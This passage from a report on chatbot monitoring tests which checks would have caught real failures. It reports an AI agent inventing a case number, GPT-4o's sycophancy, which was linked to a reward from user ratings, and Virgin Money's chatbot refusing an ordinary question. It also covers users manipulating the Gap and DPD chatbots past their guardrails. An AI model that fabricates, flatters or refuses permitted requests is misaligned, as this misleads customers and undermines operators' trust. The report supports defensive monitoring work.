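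The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't stop a retailer from scoring the emotions of customers in a chat, because they are in neither setting. It also covers only inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions or voice patterns. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* and the law firm CMS, under the European Commission's guidelines the ban doesn't cover inferring emotions from written text. The retailer could therefore also score the typed replies of its human staff without breaching this rule.

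Outside workplaces and schools, organisations that use emotion recognition have had to inform the people exposed to it since August 2, 2026, as the European Commission explains. But the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data, so a sentiment score based only on a customer's words shouldn't trigger this duty either. Data protection law still applies to the messages.

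The answer changes if the software analyses how a customer types or speaks. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the guidelines on the workplace ban include systems that infer emotions from keystrokes. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, if the retailer added a telephone chatbot that detected anger in callers' voices, it would have to tell callers about the analysis by the time it began. Converting the call to text and scoring only the words would probably avoid that duty, but the score would not reflect the caller's tone of voice.

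## Which known chatbot failures would these checks have caught?

Most of the failures in the invented appliance retailer's logs have real counterparts. The companies involved don't appear to have published similarity, topic or sentiment scores for those conversations, so the claims below about those scores are inferences from how the checks work. The VADER figures come from applying VADER's word list and rules to the quoted replies.

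Publicly known chatbot failures are a skewed sample. Most came to light because someone posted a screenshot or complained, which favours strange and funny replies. The sample also excludes replies that a guardrail blocked, because users never saw them.

### Off-topic answers at Gap and Chipotle

According to The Information, a user persuaded the clothing retailer Gap's chatbot, built on software from the startup Sierra, to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. EMARKETER's *Gap’s AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns* reports Sierra's explanation that a "bad actor" had tried to manipulate the chatbots of more than a dozen clients. Sierra said its detection system had stopped every attempt except the one at Gap, whose guardrails had the wrong settings.

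This is a vendor's account of its own product, but it offers a rare comparison of working guardrails with a faulty one, all attacked by the same person. A topic check on the message or the reply would probably have caught the answers about Nazi Germany. It is less certain to have caught the ones about sex toys, because a question about buying something resembles a shop's ordinary business. Question–answer similarity would have been high throughout, and the sentiment scores would probably have been unremarkable.

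A guardrail with the wrong settings is hard to notice because it raises no flags, and a working guardrail also raises none in a week without off-topic messages. After every settings change, an operator should send a few forbidden questions and confirm that the guardrail blocks them.

After Chipotle's chatbot wrote Python code, one developer worked out how the chat page communicated with Chipotle's servers, and another used this to connect the chatbot to a coding program, according to Gizmodo. The program's requests bypassed the chat page, so any check running there would have missed them. A topic check on the server could still have blocked them, and a daily count of replies containing code would soon have revealed the problem.

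CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) calls the incident a minor embarrassment because it didn't involve pricing, refunds, personal data or regulated advice. By that standard, topic checks work best on some of the least harmful failures.

### DPD's swearing chatbot

In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, tried to find a parcel through the delivery company DPD's chatbot. It couldn't connect him to a person, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reports in *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*. Beauchamp then got it to tell a joke, write a poem about how bad the company was, and swear.

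Question–answer similarity gives no reason to flag the replies, since Beauchamp got what he asked for. A topic check on his messages would probably have flagged the requests for a joke and a poem. A topic check on the replies might have passed the poem, which is about tracking parcels, delivery dates and drivers. An embedding comparison or a simple topic classifier could easily mistake that for normal business. A language-model judge would do better if its policy prohibited the chatbot from disparaging the company.

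Sentiment scores do surprisingly poorly as a check. When the chatbot agreed to swear, its reply opened with a swear word followed by "yeah!" and promised to do its best to be as helpful as possible. VADER gives the reply about 0.6, because "yeah", "best" and "helpful" outweigh the obscenity. The two opening words alone score about -0.4, close to the retailer's polite notice about a late return. HCAMag's *AI chatbot calls DPD 'worst delivery firm in the world'* (2024) quotes a short verse in which the chatbot called itself "a useless chatbot that can't help you". The verse scores about -0.5, which is clearly negative and about the same as the insult in the retailer's logs.

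A list of swear words would have blocked the swearing within milliseconds. The chatbot had replied to Beauchamp that it wasn't allowed to swear, so the instruction existed, but nothing outside the model enforced it. Only blocking the reply would have helped much, because Beauchamp had a screenshot as soon as it arrived, and flagging it in a report the next morning wouldn't have kept it off the internet.

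DPD said an error had occurred after a system update the day before, and that it had immediately disabled the AI part of the chatbot. A fixed set of test questions might have exposed the fault before customers did, but only if some of them tried to provoke the chatbot, because its replies to ordinary questions about parcels would probably have looked fine.

The checks might have been more useful earlier in the conversation, when Beauchamp was still asking for help. Ragas gives evasive replies a score of 0, so a monitor could have shown DPD that customers were asking for a person without success. That failure was probably far more common than replies like the poem.

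### Grok's remarks about South Africa

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users' questions publicly on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, an allegation that the country's government strongly denies. Newsday (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an employee had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation at 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

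Two questions about baseball players show that a similarity score is less likely to catch off-topic text when the rest of the reply answers the question. Someone asked Grok to confirm Max Scherzer's salary, and the answer was entirely about South Africa, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The question and reply have almost nothing in common, so a guardrail with a sensible threshold would probably have blocked the reply. When a baseball podcast asked for Gunnar Henderson's statistics, Grok answered the question and then turned to attacks on white farmers, as 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes. The correct part would have raised the score, so the reply might well have passed. Amazon's relevance filter would probably have let it through too, because it needs only one relevant chunk to pass a reply.

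A list of allowed subjects is little use for a chatbot that people may ask about anything, and a ban on politics would have blocked many legitimate answers. xAI could instead have tracked how often each subject appeared in questions and in replies. If the share of replies mentioning South Africa jumps while the share of questions about it doesn't change, something has gone wrong, whatever the operator's policy on politics.

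Grok's replies also resembled one another. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent it a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and received an answer about South African farmers. She pointed out that chatbots normally vary their answers, but these made nearly identical points. Software that compares replies with each other, rather than with the questions, could have found a cluster of near-copies in an hour's logs. This would have worked even for questions as short as Golbeck's, where any good answer might score low on similarity to the question.

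VADER would also have caught this failure, but because of the words in the replies, not their tone. The reply to Golbeck was calm, yet it contains "violence", "attacks" and "kill" and scores below -0.8, so a count of very negative replies would have risen sharply that morning. If the change had made Grok recommend cruises in every answer, sentiment scores would not have revealed the problem.

The remarks stopped within hours, according to Platformer. An hourly count might have shortened the episode, but only a check before publication could have kept the first replies off X. Someone should have reviewed the employee's change before it took effect, and xAI promised to require such a review in future. It also announced a round-the-clock monitoring team, SpaceDaily reports.

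### Virgin Money's false alarm and Woolworths' scripted small talk

In January 2025 the commentator David Birch asked a chatbot at the British bank Virgin Money whether two ISAs, a type of tax-free savings account, could be merged. It told him not to "use words like that" and threatened to end the chat. Hogg (2025), in *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word ‘virgin’*, reports that the chatbot had apparently mistaken the bank's own name for an insult. The bank said the cause was more complicated than a ban on one word, and removed the chatbot, an older model with basic language processing.

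In this case, a check caused the failure. The chatbot reprimanded a customer for asking an ordinary question about savings instead of answering it.

The question–answer similarity score would probably have been low, because a reprimand about language has little to do with merging accounts. That would have put the reply near the bottom of a daily list, among correct refusals, where staff could have recognised it in seconds. VADER scores the reply at about 0.05, almost neutral, because "please" counts as positive. A topic judge told to pass all refusals would have passed it, but a tone judge told to fail replies that blame the customer should have failed it.

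Blocking the reprimand would have spared Birch the insult but still left him without an answer. The bank needed to find the faulty rule, and could have done so by running the chatbot on a few hundred ordinary messages from its logs, many of which must contain the word "Virgin". Counting how often each rule rejects a message, and reading a few examples for each, would find similar mistakes in a live service.

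People also wrote the odd replies in a case from February 2026. Customers of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths said that its telephone assistant, Olive, had started talking about its mother. After one customer gave a date of birth, Olive said its mother was born in the same year. According to eNCA's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human*, the company said an employee had written the birthday lines several years earlier to make Olive more personal. Woolworths removed them after complaints.

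A topic check would probably have flagged Olive's remarks about its mother. A sentiment score would not have, because the remarks were meant to be friendly. The question–answer similarity score is hard to guess, since a date and a remark about a birth year are somewhat related. CUSUM looks for changes over time, so it would not have helped either if Olive had been making these remarks for years.

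Scripted lines are at least easy to check, because there is a fixed number of them and someone can read them all before a customer hears any.

### Polite, on-topic and wrong

The best-known case similar to the retailer's false refund promise involved Air Canada's chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that someone who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same reply linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied, but Air Canada refused. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

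The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, October 2026) still used the ruling as its example in discussing liability for South African companies.

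All three scores would have missed the error. The question and the reply were both about bereavement fares, which were plainly within the chatbot's scope. The reply's opening sentence does get a VADER sentiment score of about -0.8, but only because it contains the word "death" twice. A correct answer could have opened with the same sentence, so the low score doesn't indicate an error.

Comparing the reply with the linked page would have caught the contradiction if the comparison had looked at what each text claims. Cosine similarity between the two would probably have been high despite the contradiction. A judge given both texts and asked whether the page supports each statement in the reply should have found it.

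The tribunal never learned what kind of chatbot it was. If the answer was stored text, Air Canada could have found the error before launch by checking every stored answer once. If a language model wrote it, the comparison would have needed to run on each reply, as a guardrail. A monitor would have been too late for Moffatt, who booked the first flight the same day. It could still have protected later customers sooner than the complaint did, since Air Canada admitted the "misleading words" almost three months after the conversation.

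New York City's chatbot for business owners gave false answers for much longer. In 2024, reporters found that it told businesses they could take a cut of employees' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal in the city. The city added warnings, corrected some answers and seems to have limited the questions the chatbot would accept, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Limiting the questions doesn't prevent false answers on permitted subjects. The chatbot stayed online until early 2026.

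#### Which document should the reply match?

A check that compares a reply with another text is only as reliable as that text. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how the toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap suspended its AI agent in July 2026. A customer had received an email saying that a subscription would go from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24, more than doubling the price per roll. The "24" was a typo for 48, so the actual rise was about 5%. When the customer queried the email, the agent confirmed the wrong price and apologised for the unclear message.

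The reply was relevant and courteous, and it agreed with the company's own email, so a check against that email would have passed it. Only a comparison with the current price list would have caught the mistake.

Sometimes no document contains the answer. In spring 2026 a chatbot called Quinn at the car dealer BMW Toronto offered Zack Giacomelli C$27,162.79 for a used car. Quinn had expressed sympathy for Giacomelli's car troubles, according to *Dealership revoked offer to buy back customer's BMW, blaming wayward AI chatbot* (Harris, 2026), so its replies would presumably have passed a tone check. The dealer soon withdrew the offer. Its sales manager later explained that, after a miscommunication by an employee, the chatbot had mistaken the amount Giacomelli owed for the amount the dealer would pay (The Drive, 2026). The dealer honoured the offer after the broadcaster CBC contacted it.

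No policy page lists the right price for a particular car. A simple guardrail could hold back any reply that offers money until an employee approves it. Such replies are easy to detect and probably few, and a short delay does much less harm than a wrong offer.

Mitchell also describes a user of Facebook's AI support agent who spent days asking for a person. The agent said it was passing the case on and gave a case number. When the user asked whether it had made the number up, the agent agreed that it had. A chatbot's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, particularly when the user has suggested the answer. Software can reliably test whether the case number is real by looking it up in the company's ticket system before the reply is sent.

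### The flattering GPT-4o update

Agreeing with a customer's mistake is a mild form of sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time.

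OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why extensive testing didn't stop the update. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new model while others kept the old one, and the small group seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and launched the update.

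User approval was a particularly weak safeguard because it had probably helped cause the problem. The update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have combined to cause the problem. Testing a model by asking the same users whether they are pleased will tend to repeat the error.

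Question–answer similarity would probably have stayed level or risen, since a sycophantic reply repeats much of what the user wrote. A topic check would have had little to flag, because ChatGPT is allowed to discuss almost any topic. Average sentiment might have risen with the praise, or fallen where the model echoed a user's anger. On a dashboard that treats higher scores as better, a rise in similarity or sentiment would have looked like an improvement.

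The sentiment score could still have helped here. The update affected a great many replies at once, so an alarm set for rises as well as falls in the average score could have gone off on the first day. But it would have shown only that the wording had changed, which OpenAI already expected. Someone would still have had to read the replies and decide whether the change was for the worse.

The retailer could test its chatbot directly for sycophancy by asking the same question twice, each time as a user who expects the opposite answer. It could send "I'm sure the warranty covers a dropped kettle, doesn't it?" and then "I'm sure the warranty doesn't cover a dropped kettle, does it?" A chatbot that agrees both times is wrong at least once, and software can count how often this happens across a few hundred pairs. The retailer could run the pairs before every change of model and block the change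 if the count rises.

OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. The company changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began a rollback to the old version that took about 24 hours. It has since said it will test for sycophancy before launches and is prepared to block a launch on testers' impressions even when its metrics are good.

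### Failures and checks compared

The table assumes that each check examines the chatbot's reply and that the topic check has a reasonable description of the chatbot's scope. "Before" marks a remedy that can work before the customer sees the reply, and "after" marks one that finds the problem in the logs. All entries except the VADER results are inferences.

| Failure | Question–answer similarity | Topic check | Sentiment score | What else would catch it |
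|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic answer on request (Gap, Chipotle) | misses | catches | misses | topic check on the message (before) |
| Swearing on request (DPD) | misses | probably misses | misses; VADER gives 0.6 | list of swear words (before) |
| Mocking the company (DPD) | misses | may miss, since the words are about parcels | probably flags the short verse; VADER gives about -0.5 | judge with a rule against it (before or after) |
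| Political remark instead of an answer (Grok) | catches | only if the subject is banned | flags it because of violent words | review of prompt changes (before); search for near-identical replies (after) |
| Political remark added to an answer (Grok) | may miss | only if the subject is banned | probably flags it for the same reason | the same two remedies |
| Scripted personal chatter (Woolworths) | unclear | catches | misses | reading the scripts (before) |
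| Wrongly rejected question (Virgin Money) | low score, like a correct refusal | misses if it passes refusals | misses; VADER gives 0.05 | tests with ordinary messages (before); counts of each rule's rejections (after) |
| False policy or price (Air Canada, New York City, Who Gives A Crap) | misses | misses | misses | comparison with the current policy, law or price list (before or after) |
| Mistaken offer (BMW Toronto) | misses | misses | misses | staff approval for any offer of money (before) |
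| Invented case number (Facebook) | misses | misses | misses | look-up in the ticket system (before) |
| Flattery and excessive agreement (GPT-4o) | misses | misses | may rise, which looks like an improvement | paired test questions and expert testers (before) |
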